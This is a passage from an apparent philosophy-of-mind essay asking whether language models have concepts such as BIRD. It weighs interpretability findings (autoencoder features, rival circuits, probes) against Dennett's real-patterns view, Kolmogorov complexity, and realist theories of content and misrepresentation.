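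An autoencoder has two vectors for each feature, one for detecting it and one for rebuilding the activations from it. Paulo and Belrose used each kind of vector to pair the features of the two autoencoders, maximizing the average similarity between paired vectors. They called a feature shared if both of its vectors gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 percent of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

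Many of the unshared features made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description of it predicted well when it would be active. Its partner in the other autoencoder responded to something unrelated, and their cosine similarity was about 0.10. Shared features were easier to describe on average. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger autoencoders had less of it. An older type of autoencoder was more stable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly concludes that autoencoders that function well do not necessarily reproduce the same features.

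Suppose two autoencoders are trained on the same network, and one has a feature for birds while the other has separate features for songbirds, poultry and seabirds. If a network had the concept BIRD only when an autoencoder had a single feature for it, we would conclude from the first autoencoder that the network has the concept and from the second that it doesn't. The code-length test avoids this conflict because a sender can state BIRD as a short combination of the three narrower features, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

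### Eighty-five circuits for one task

A *circuit* is a part of a network that reproduces some behavior of the whole. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits in a network so small that they could try every one. The network computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of several ways to do this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

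The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and 85 of its circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, a circuit's neurons had about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates such as AND and OR. Méloux and colleagues also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, so that changing the neurons had the same effect on the output as changing the matching steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

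Larger networks had more rival interpretations. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. A bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs. A list of the right answers takes four bits, so no algorithm could describe the network's behavior more briefly, and we have no reason based on the behavior to prefer one algorithm over another. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of interpretations fell, at least up to four gates. So richer behavior seems to leave fewer rival interpretations, though the digit network suggests that many can remain. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra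 neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

Many of these rivals matter little for attributing concepts. If the same algorithm fits two groups of neurons, the researcher can choose either group and get the same predictions. The choice matters more if a neuron detects "both inputs are on" under one interpretation and "at least one is on" under another. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. A defender of real patterns will take this option, but then has to say when two explanations really differ.

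### When two interpretations count as one

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets them test whether two networks work in the same way without first finding out how either works. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behavior, then measure how well a linear formula can translate one network's activations into another's. Two networks get a high *congruity* score, on a scale from 0 to 1, if a network is no closer to its own variants than to the other network.

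For their first test, they used networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They designed six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that detect duplicates by counting, and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms.

They then studied language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

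This work reduces the number of genuine rivals, since two interpretations that fit exactly the same networks are two ways of stating the same claim. It doesn't help with Ella, because Brown and Jones make different predictions. Equivalence also depends on how much detail an interpretation includes. As Sun and Toneva point out, a complete description of a network's computation counts as an interpretation, though a useless one. At the other extreme, "the input goes in and the answer comes out" fits every network that gives the same answers.

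### Putnam's rock and the untrained network

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that we can interpret even a rock as carrying out any computation. His argument relies on what Schweizer calls a simple mapping account, on which a physical system performs a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of slightly different states. Suppose a calculator adds 2 and 2 in four steps. If we map the rock's state at noon to the first step, its state a second later to the second, and so on, then on this account the rock has added 2 and 2.

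An obvious reply is that the mapping supplies all of the computation. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* illustrates this with a list of whole numbers, which we could also map to the steps of any computation, one number per step. Such a mapping only lists the steps, and doesn't even give us a way to use the rock to find the sum of 3 and 5.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for neural networks. They studied the kind of experiment Millière proposes, in which a researcher replaces part of a network's activations and checks whether the output changes as some algorithm predicts. The researcher uses a map between the activations and the algorithm's intermediate results to determine what to replace. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, but the definition of the test doesn't require linearity.

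Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, any network matches any algorithm, given fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations and that at least one activation leads to each possible output. Roughly speaking, a powerful enough map can then recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself and select an activation that produces the required output.

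Their experiments confirmed this. Untrained language models, whose weights are random, matched an algorithm for the John and Mary task with 100 percent accuracy, though an untrained model can't do the task. If such maps were allowed in the bird example, even an untrained network would have the concept BIRD.

Sutter and colleagues found that, as training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. This suggests a solution, because the complexity of the map is informative even when its accuracy isn't. They see no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity, but code length is a natural candidate, since it measures both in bits.

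### What a lookup table saves

Suppose a critic flips a coin for each of 10,000 passages and builds a decoder that reads "heads" or "tails" off the activations without error. On Dennett's view, this doesn't show that the network has a concept of heads passages, and the same reply works for the rock. The decoder can succeed only by storing the result of each flip, which takes 10,000 bits, as many as sending the labels without the network. It also does no better than chance on a new passage.

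But the reply is incomplete, because a flexible decoder can use the same weights for every passage instead of storing each answer separately. An untrained network's activations may contain the words of a passage in scrambled form, and a large decoder could learn to unscramble them and then recognize birds by itself. Suppose the decoder takes 500,000 bits to describe and labels about 95 percent of new passages correctly. It saves about 0.71 bits per label, so after about 700,000 passages, using it takes fewer bits than listing the labels. If the same decoder can recognize 1,000 concepts, each concept's share of the description is 500 bits, so about 700 passages per concept are enough.

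The untrained network then passes a test that uses only the labels, even on new passages. The decoder would have done at least as well with the text itself, without the activations, but a large decoder could also replace a trained network in this way. The two networks differ in how much decoding is left to do. In the earlier invented example, learning a bird probe for a trained network took about 1,200 bits. A defender of real patterns should therefore count how much the network shortens the decoder, and also look at the network's behavior, since an untrained network has no tendency to continue passages about birds with "feathers".

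### Short programs as interpretations

To make this a general rule, we need a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on the type of decoder. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string *S*, written *K(S)*, is the length of the shortest program that outputs *S*. Chaitin used it to define randomness. A million digits that repeat "01" have very low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times.

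The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the program "B" prints the bird labels for all 10,000 passages. But any general-purpose language can run programs from another through an interpreter, a program that translates them. The two languages' values of *K(S)* therefore differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on *S*. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it could determine the result for 10,000 labels, because an interpreter of 20,000 bits is longer than the list of labels. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, follow other writers in requiring a very small reference machine, which limits how much of the answer can be built into the language.

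Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, used this measure to rank rival interpretations of a physical system as a computer, preferring the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. Each interpretation consists of one function that maps the system's physical states to the computer's states and another that maps the computer's inputs to things an experimenter could do to the system. Facts about what the computer would do with other inputs must also have counterparts in the physical system.

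*Really Real Patterns* (2021) applies the same idea to patterns in general. According to the Santa Fe Institute, the paper's view is that the more complex an interpretation a pattern needs, the less likely the pattern is to be real. The institute's example is a study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that correlated with taking another's social perspective. The researchers did this to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data.

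To apply the rule to BIRD, the researcher first states the pattern: some passages put the model in a bird state, and in that state it predicts feathers, eggs and beaks. She then writes a program that computes from the activations whether the model is in that state, and checks that the program is still right when she changes the passage or edits the activations. Finally, she counts the program's bits. The program might need only a direction and a threshold for a trained network, but it would need the 500,000-bit decoder for an untrained one and would have to list every step for a rock.

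Millhouse's rule also handles the pressure of a gas better than Dennett's does. Knowing the pressure barely helps to compress a description of the molecules, but a short program can compute the pressure from their behavior, which is enough to satisfy Millhouse's rule.

A short program can still pick out something useless, such as whether a particular activation is above zero, so the researcher also has to require that the pattern help with prediction. A program can also be short but hard to relate to anything people understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) separates the bits needed to describe a network's parts and their connections from the bits needed to relate those parts to human concepts. Splitting a network into simpler parts improves the explanation only if it shortens the description of the parts by at least as many bits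 as it adds to the work of relating them to concepts. Gauderis and colleagues regard the number of bits needed to relate parts to concepts as subjective, since it depends on what the interpreter already knows. An ornithologist might need very few bits to say what a direction for wading birds responds to.

### Excluding redundant patterns

Even a strict limit on interpretations leaves patterns that differ only by useless additions. Suñé and Martínez exclude these with conditional Kolmogorov complexity. *K(S | T)* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *S* given *T* as input. If *T* contains useful information about *S*, this program is shorter than the shortest one that outputs *S* without *T*.

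Suñé and Martínez's example starts with three random strings, A₁, A₂ and A₃, of 200 megabytes each. The dataset *D* contains all three in a row, twice. Since random strings can't be compressed, *K(D)* is about 600 megabytes. Someone who already has A₁ needs only about 400 more, so A₁ is a pattern in *D*. Now let *Q* be A₁ followed by 200 megabytes of unrelated noise. *Q* is just as helpful as A₁, because a program can discard the noise. They argue that Ladyman and Ross's definition wrongly counts *Q* as real.

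Always preferring the shorter pattern would be a mistake, since half of A₂ is shorter than A₁ but gives different information. Suñé and Martínez instead call *Q* dispensable for *D* if there is another pattern *P* such that

*K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P)* and *K(P) < K(Q)*

In words, *Q* adds nothing for someone who has *P*, and *P* is simpler. When *P* is A₁, this condition excludes *Q*. In their view, a pattern is real if it helps to describe at least one dataset and isn't dispensable for that dataset.

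The rule would exclude a concept such as "bird, with a random number attached", because BIRD is simpler and saves just as many bits. But it keeps both Jones's and Brown's interpretations of Ella, because in the invented figures adding either one to the other saves 90 bits. Someone who agrees with Dennett about Ella should want a rule that excludes trivial variants and keeps true rivals.

Suñé and Martínez admit that their definition has a loophole. If someone writes out a random string twice and calls the result a dataset, the string is a real pattern in it. They reply that only genuine datasets from empirical research should count, but leave it to others to say what makes a dataset genuine. The loophole matters for language models because researchers choose the inputs. A researcher could make almost any label, however strange, worth stating by asking only questions to which it is the answer.

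### McAllister's doubt that any pattern is unreal

McAllister thinks that the search for a dividing line is hopeless. Mathematically, any dataset *E* is the sum of any pattern *A* we like and a remainder:

*E(x) = A(x) + R_A(x)*

McAllister rejects the proposed ways of separating real patterns from the rest and argues that all patterns in a dataset are real. The world causes the whole dataset, so each component must have a cause in the world. One scientist may use as evidence what another treats as noise. For example, astronomers studying the spectra of stars ignored the lines that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere had added to their data. R. Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines to study how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century.

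The ozone example shows that discarded data can contain a pattern, but not that every component of the data is one. Suppose a thermometer reads 20 degrees, and someone splits this into 7 and 13. The heating explains the 20, but we learn nothing about the heating from the 7, because the person chose that number and the 13 only makes up the difference. In the same way, we can write any set of activations as a drawing of a penguin plus a remainder. But the sender then has to describe both the drawing and a remainder that is about as complicated as the original data, so including the drawing makes the message longer. A deflationist can reject the drawing for that reason alone, since a deflationist only asks whether a pattern helps to describe this network.

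Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, responds differently to critics who invent what she calls philosophically perverse patterns. In her view, a bare definition of "pattern" doesn't have to exclude them, because scientific methodology should do that. *Computation in Context* (2024) responds similarly to Putnam's argument, holding that computation is not trivial relative to a particular labeling of a system's states, and that there can be good reasons for choosing one labeling over another. One such reason for using the label "bird" is that people sorted animals into birds and non-birds long before anyone recorded a network's activations. But if methodology is what excludes perverse patterns, then "the network has BIRD" has to mean more than that BIRD is a pattern in the network. It also has to include the size of the saving, the computation allowed and the kinds of input tested.

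### How much disagreement the account can accept

Saying that a model has a concept is informative only if some models lack it. A researcher can check whether her test excludes any models by repeating her whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy also passes, her test is too lax.

To deal with rivals, she can collect every description whose code length is within, say, 10 bits of the shortest one. If we treat code lengths as probabilities, a lead of 10 bits corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1, so these are the descriptions that the evidence hasn't clearly ruled out. She then compares their predictions for a wide range of new passages. If they agree about 97 percent of the passages and differ only about cases that people also disagree about, such as roast chickens and rubber ducks, "the model has BIRD" is very informative. If some of the descriptions use "flying animal"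 instead and disagree with the others about every kiwi and bat, she can't yet attribute BIRD, only one of the two concepts or something close to both.

The researcher is in a much better position than Brown and Jones, who have only one Ella to observe and can't repeat her life. She can write as many passages about kiwis and bats as she likes, rerun the network from the same starting point and edit its activations. She should therefore be able to break most ties between rival concepts in a network. If two descriptions still save the same number of bits after these tests but conflict about some passages, as in Ella's case, she should attribute only what they have in common. Where they conflict, the account gives her no reason to say that the model is using one concept rather than the other.

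## What realists about content object

Realists about content want to attribute more than what two equally short descriptions have in common. They hold that a state has its content because of facts that don't depend on how useful the attribution is, such as what causes the state, what it does inside the system or why the system came to have it. If such facts make a network's state represent birds, then "flying animal" is the wrong description of it, however many bits that description saves.

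### What produces the pattern

Realists about content object that a compact description can predict something well without explaining it. A tide table predicts high water at Dover and is much shorter than a record of every wave, but it doesn't explain the tides as the moon does. Jerry Fodor wanted an account of beliefs that identifies the causes of behavior. He thought that thinking consists of operations on symbols in an inner language. On his view, someone who thinks that birds have feathers has a sentence-like structure in her head, with one symbol for birds and another for feathers, and this structure causes her to say "feathers" when someone asks what birds have. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that such explanations would match everyday explanations by belief step by step. The patterns of activation in a neural network don't match beliefs in such a transparent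 way.

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, raises the realist's question more generally by asking why the description works. When we say that someone believes it is raining, we pick out what makes her take an umbrella, not what makes her laugh uncontrollably. Realists answer that she has a state that represents rain. Someone who reports only that the attribution predicts well seems to have no answer.

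Dennett replied to Fodor that visible order need not come from parts arranged in the same order. Many small causes can jointly produce it if selection has kept the ones that do, as with the bird's wing. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) mention a possible example. Some researchers think that the network trained on Othello works out its moves from the board with thousands of narrow rules and no general principle. But Goldstein and Levinstein also mention a network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. It placed the numbers on a circle and added them there, so its internal structure closely matches the arithmetic, as Fodor would expect.

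Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether a network's parts match the pattern. The pattern can predict equally well even if they don't, so Fodor's demand for matching structures is too strong. The demand for some explanation is fair, but training provides one. It kept the narrow rules because together they produced legal moves.

In *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, Engel (1995) complains that Dennett's notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate, and that Dennett never discusses exactly how beliefs relate to more physical levels. Little such discussion was possible for people, but a defender who requires a language model's concepts to shorten the description of its activations has to specify where in the activations each concept appears, and include the bits this takes in the description's length.

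### Look-up tables and Block's machine

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends a milder realism, with no inner sentences. Yetman argues that representations drive at least some of what language models do, and lists four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent a feature:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit this information.
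- Exploiting it makes the system's behavior toward the feature *robust*, meaning that small changes in circumstances don't upset it.
- The state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behavior.

Yetman wants to exclude the possibility that the model is a *look-up table*, a stored list that pairs each input with an output. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, so inputs outside the training data are a good test. In one version of the Othello experiment, the researchers left a quarter of all possible games out of the training data. The network still made legal moves 99.98 percent of the time in ordinary games, compared with 99.99 percent after normal training.

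In another test, researchers gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical color codes with color names, all from one part of the color spectrum, and asked it to name colors from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the researchers scrambled the pairs at random. Because the model might have memorized the codes from web pages, the researchers also rotated the system of colors, which gave every color a new code but kept the relations between colors the same. The model then scored 36 percent, which is hard to explain by memorization.

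A defender of look-up tables could say that the table is approximate. A translation program might group the unfamiliar word "kitty" with "kitten" because they share several pairs of letters, and so give the right French word. Yetman replies that such groups already represent features of the input. Yetman responds similarly to the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of a language model to a blurry, compressed image of the web, arguing that compression is one way a model could form representations.

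A follower of Dennett can accept nearly all of this, and even Yetman's reason for talking about representations fits Dennett's view. If we attribute a goal and a sense of place to a squirrel, one explanation covers every route by which it reaches a bird feeder. An explanation in terms of its neurons would have to differ for each route. The shorter explanation provides the kind of saving that counts on the real-patterns view.

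Yetman argues that no behavior can settle whether a system has a representation. In Yetman's example, Maha is driving home from work when she gets a call asking her to pick up her children from school, and she arrives home with them. She may have used a map, in her head or on her phone, but she may also have tried every road, or have a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. This example only shows that one trip is too little data. If Maha still arrived promptly from twenty different starting points, with some of the roads closed, the habit of turning right would predict her routes very badly.

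Ned Block described a machine that stores a reply for every conversation it could have up to some length. The replies are those his aunt Bertha would give, so within that length it talks about birds exactly as she does, and observing more of its behavior wouldn't distinguish them. If attributing the concept BIRD shortens a description of the aunt's answers, it shortens a description of the machine's answers by the same amount, although the machine only finds an entry and prints it.

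Nobody could build the machine, because the table would be too large. If a conversation runs to 200 words and could continue in only ten ways at each word, the table needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So in practice, good answers to unfamiliar questions are strong evidence that a system isn't using a look-up table. But Block's argument only requires that the machine be possible in principle, because a definition of having a concept should apply correctly to possible cases as well as actual ones.

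If behavior is enough for having a concept, the machine has BIRD, and someone who follows Dennett on the chess program's early queen has to accept this. Someone whose version of the view also describes the inside of the system can reject it. The machine's internal state is the address of an entry, and no short rule picks out the addresses of conversations about birds. Finding them requires reading each conversation and recognizing the birds in it. The machine also fails the editing test, because changing an entry changes only one reply, and no small edit changes the answers about feathers, eggs and beaks together. Block's objection therefore works only against the purely behavioral version.

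### Bird, bird or bat, or bird text

A direction in a network that passes all these tests might carry the content BIRD, "bird or bat", or "text of the kind written about birds". Realists have three main kinds of theory for choosing between such contents.

*Informational* theories start from what a state indicates, as smoke indicates fire. In Fred Dretske's version, a state carries the information that there is a bird if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of a bird is 1. Other versions require only that the state makes a bird more likely. Probability alone can't choose the right content, though, because

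*P(bird or bat | state) ≥ P(bird | state)*

whatever the state is. A broader content is always at least as probable, so a theory that picked the most probable content would end up with "something or other".

Fodor's solution was *asymmetric dependence*, which Goldstein and Levinstein explain with zebras. A painted mule can make someone think ZEBRA, but it wouldn't if zebras didn't, whereas zebras would still cause the thought if painted mules didn't. In the same way, if passages about bats activate the direction only because they resemble passages about birds, the direction's content is BIRD. A researcher could look for this by training the network to stop responding to bats and checking whether it still responds to birds, then trying the reverse.

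The asymmetric-dependence condition does worse with text. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, notes that informational theories have trouble excluding the intermediate causes of a thought, such as the cat-shaped pattern on the retina when a cat causes the thought. For a language model, the intermediate cause is text. Birds affect the direction only through what people write, and that writing would affect it even if there were no birds. On the face of it, asymmetric dependence therefore makes the direction's content "bird text" rather than BIRD. Goldstein and Levinstein think that a long causal chain, from cats to text about cats to activations, can still be enough for reference. They add that a barometer represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, since a drop in air pressure causes both the storm and the reading. These are good reasons to keep BIRD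 as a candidate, but they don't exclude "bird text".

According to *functional* theories, also called teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on what the state is for. In Ruth Millikan's version, natural selection determines this function, and a state is about cats if its natural function is to indicate cats. The standard example is the state that makes a frog shoot out its tongue. Egan reports that defenders of such theories have variously said that this state represents a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. All three were present when the tongue fed the frog's ancestors.

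Nicholas Shea's theory covers learning as well as evolution. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that, on this theory, a system's task is to produce the outcomes that stabilized its behavior in the past. Frogs kept the habit of snapping at little black things because those things were usually nutritious, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed at its task. For a network, the stabilizing process is training. This gives a clear reason to prefer BIRD to "bird or bat" as the content, because training adjusted the network whenever it lost accuracy by predicting feathers for bats.

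Training favors the text, however, when a model learns only to predict the next token. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. In the first stage of training, only what people write affects the model's settings, so "Warsaw" remains a success. Many models then go through a second stage, in which people rate answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. False answers lose points for being false, so Williams thinks that such models can acquire tasks that involve getting facts about the world right.

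*Structural* theories hold that a state represents things as a map does, by having parts whose relations match the relations between those things. In rats' brains, certain cells respond to particular places, and cells for neighboring places tend to be active together. Researchers have found similar matches in language models, where the activations for color words are arranged somewhat like the colors themselves and the activations for events lie roughly in order of date.

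Williams warns that such matches are easy to find. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, without the frog representing asteroids. A match counts only if the system exploits it, doing better at its task when the match is closer. A match between activations and colors might also be a side effect of how people use color words. They use "turquoise" and "navy" in patterns that reflect how the colors are related, and the model may be exploiting the patterns in the words.

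A network exploits a structure only if its processing responds to relations between activations, and there is some evidence that this happens. When a model answers that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, its middle layers add a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". Researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, and the model often gave the right capital, such as Beijing for China, or came closer to it. The edit had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

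Williams proposes testing which structure a model uses by editing its activations to match either the real world or the statistics of words more closely, and seeing which edit improves its performance more. The world and the statistics can differ because writers may, for example, mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital. In a similar experiment, researchers moved two language models' activations for a city away from its true latitude and longitude, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Moving the activations closer helped only slightly. Williams points out that the researchers didn't try the same with the statistics of words, and that they scored the models on whether their answers were true, although both had been trained only to predict text. Williams concludes that learning from text alone doesn't in principle prevent a model from representing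 the world beyond text, and that only further experiments can show which models do.

This answers an argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages and starts sending replies. It has never seen a coconut, so they think it can't mean anything by "coconut". But a structure that the octopus exploits could connect its states to coconuts even if it never encounters one. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

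### How far the deflationist can choose

A deflationist can separate BIRD from "bird or bat" by testing passages about bats, which is how the researcher ruled out her other proxies. "Bird text" seems harder to rule out, because everything the model receives is text. But what people usually write about birds is sometimes false. Suppose the researcher asks a model 1,000 questions about birds. For 900 of them, the answer people usually give is true. The other 100 are about popular mistakes, such as the belief that ostriches bury their heads in the sand. The model answers the 900 correctly, gives the true answer to 80 of the others, and repeats the popular mistake on the remaining 20.

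A description based on the facts about birds is wrong about 20 answers, and correcting it takes about 141 bits. A description based on what people usually write is wrong about 80 answers, and correcting it takes about 402 bits. A critic may reply that "what careful authors write" does as well as the facts, because careful authors write the truth about ostriches. But then the sender has to tell the receiver which authors are careful. If the only short way to do so is to say that they are the ones who get birds right, the description still depends on the facts about birds. For a model that did follow popular opinion, the description based on what people usually write would need fewer bits of correction, as Williams would expect of a model that had only learned to predict text.

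This answers part of the determinacy objection. Where the savings remain equal, the deflationist accepts that nothing decides between the candidate contents. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) headed his reply to the realist Georges Rey "Superficialism vs. Hysterical Realism", which suggests he had little patience with demands for anything more determinate. Orlandi is right that conceding this indeterminacy doesn't show that content is absent. A toad's neurons may represent something even if we can't say exactly what, and some candidates are better than others.

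Functional theories can sometimes determine a state's content where savings can't, but they do so by appealing to history. Suppose a computer fault happens to produce a file with exactly the same weights as a trained model. The two networks would give the same answers and respond in the same way to every edit. On a theory like Shea's, the trained network could represent birds and the accidental one couldn't, at least at first. Realists can say that history matters because it explains why the trained network succeeds. A deflationist will reply that the networks differ only in how they came about, and that the concept supports the same predictions about what both will do. The disagreement seems to be about what we want the word "content" for. In any case, using history to choose between contents has a drawback, since someone with full access to a network but no record of its training couldn't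 tell what any of its states were about.

### Exceptions and errors

Realists object that anyone who has a concept can misapply it, whereas a pattern can only have exceptions. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not where they had calculated it would be, and they eventually explained the exception by discovering Neptune. Nobody thought that Uranus had made a mistake. But if a language model produces the sentence "Kiwi birds have fur", we want to say that the model made a mistake.

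Code length can't settle whether a model misapplies one concept or correctly applies another. Suppose a model treats all birds alike except for kiwis. We can describe it as having the concept BIRD and being wrong about kiwis, or as having the slightly narrower concept "bird other than a kiwi" and applying it perfectly. Both descriptions convey the same information about how the model treats birds, so they take about the same number of bits, but the model is in error only on the first.

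Realist theories do distinguish correct states from mistaken ones, though not always easily. On Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that there is a bird only if there is one, which leaves no room for mistakes. He therefore tied content to what the state indicated during a learning period, so that the state could be wrong later. On a functional theory, a state is wrong when it occurs without the thing it is supposed to indicate. Harding's test for misrepresentation is to correct the state and check whether the answer improves. This can show that a particular state was responsible for the answer, but the experimenter must already know which direction counts as a correction.

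One deflationist reply is that the intentional stance includes a norm, since it starts from the beliefs a system *ought* to have. Saying that a kiwi has fur is then an error because a rational agent with the model's evidence would have known better. This reply is good, but the norm comes from the assumption of rationality, not from the shorter description.

Behavior also reveals part of the difference between exceptions and errors. Suppose someone reminds the model that kiwis are birds. If it says it was mistaken, withdraws its answer and also corrects what it said about eggs, "BIRD with a mistake" predicts this better than the narrower concept does. If it insists that kiwis are birds of a furry kind, the narrower concept may fit better. Uranus, by contrast, doesn't change its orbit when someone points out that it deviates from the prediction. Correction gives the deflationist a reason to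 treat some exceptions as errors, although a model that accepted every correction, including false ones, would show only that it was compliant.

More radically, Yetman drops the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent, because mistakes in a representation don't always match failures in behavior. Someone can reliably fail with an accurate map by holding it upside down, or succeed with a map that shows only the highways correctly by staying on them. Dropping the requirement seems too quick for concepts, since whoever attributes BIRD to a model usually wants to be able to say that it got the kiwi wrong.

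The objection therefore still applies to anyone who holds that having a concept is only a matter of compression and prediction. A deflationist can still attribute the concept on those grounds alone, but can call an exception an error only by appealing to some other standard: rationality, the model's training, or its users' purposes.

### DeVita on attributing too much

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism gives mental states to systems that don't have them. An observer can predict what a robot vacuum cleaner will do by supposing it wants to clean the apartment, and can make sense of the chess computer Deep Blue by saying it knows how to play chess. DeVita thinks these descriptions may account for the behavior and still be false, because Deep Blue may only be calculating. Words such as "belief" and "emotion" ordinarily refer to states of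 living creatures with brains, so when researchers use them for a model, readers are likely to assume it has the same kind of state. DeVita's main example is Anthropic's talk of "functional emotions". Whether a model has states that function as emotions depends on what emotions are, which philosophers and scientists disagree about.

DeVita finds Chalmers's quasi-beliefs psychological in name only and fears that they would hide whatever states a model does have. DeVita proposes "cognitive graphs" instead. In a *K-state*, which corresponds to knowledge, a query leads to an information base, and from there to an output. A *B-state*, which corresponds to belief, adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1 to the output. A *D-state*, which corresponds to desire, ranks the possible outputs relative to a goal.

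DeVita is right that familiar words can mislead, and the vacuum cleaner is a fair objection to the view that successful prediction is enough to attribute a desire. Code length partly answers the objection, as with ELIZA, because a few rules about walls and dust may describe the vacuum cleaner's movements without any desire. But the cognitive graphs have the opposite fault, because the K-state doesn't distinguish a language model from a library catalog, which also takes a query, searches stored information and returns an output. The B-state is more informative because it includes a number, but that number looks very much like a degree of belief. If it predicts how the model will bet and decide, as Smolin and Wilder found that a single degree of belief often does, then it functions as a belief under another name.

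DeVita's more basic objection is that models lack the brain states and motives that terms such as "knowing" refer to. Interpretationists deny that the terms refer to such states, so this part of the argument assumes what it needs to show. DeVita's warning about readers is still good advice. Someone who writes that a model has the concept BIRD should say which tests it passed, because many readers will otherwise assume more than the tests show.

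### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the more drastic conclusion stated in their title, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only through the speaker's intentions, and that language models don't have the necessary intentions.

Their main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Suppose Sita sees something there, thinks it is the animal, and says this sentence. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, although it would be true on the others' reading. So her intention determines what "bat" meant. If a model produces the sentence without any such intention, nothing determines which meaning "bat" has. They extend the argument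 to every expression, since any string of letters could belong to many possible languages, and only a speaker's attitudes tie it to one of them.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that a speaker can borrow a meaning from a community. A student who has read only one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still use his name to refer to him. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing also requires an intention. Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor.

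They don't require speakers to think about their intentions. They define an implicit intention as a connection from an inner representation to behavior, so Sita intends "bat" to refer to the animal if her thought about the animal explains her words. But they say a model can't have even an implicit intention, because it encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This is true only of the model's initial vector for the word, before its layers have taken the surrounding text into account. A researcher could train a probe on the later vectors to tell the two meanings apart, then steer the model from one to the other and see whether what it writes changes to match, for example from wings to cricket. If it did, the model would have something close to an implicit intention in their sense.

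Hattangadi and Schoubye give other reasons for doubt. The model's basic units often aren't words, and the program picks each next token partly at random. The same kind of network can also learn from brain scans or protein sequences, and they think it has no way to encode that its vectors stand for language. These facts make models very different from Sita, but they are weaker evidence that nothing in a trained model is about bats, because they describe how the model takes in and emits text, not what it computes in between.

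Even if the argument is sound, its conclusion is only about what a network's outputs mean. Goldstein and Levinstein compare a network to someone who pronounces French sentences without understanding French. Her words may mean nothing when she says them, but she still has concepts. The network could likewise have the concept BIRD even if its sentences, strictly speaking, meant nothing.

### Agreement between the two camps

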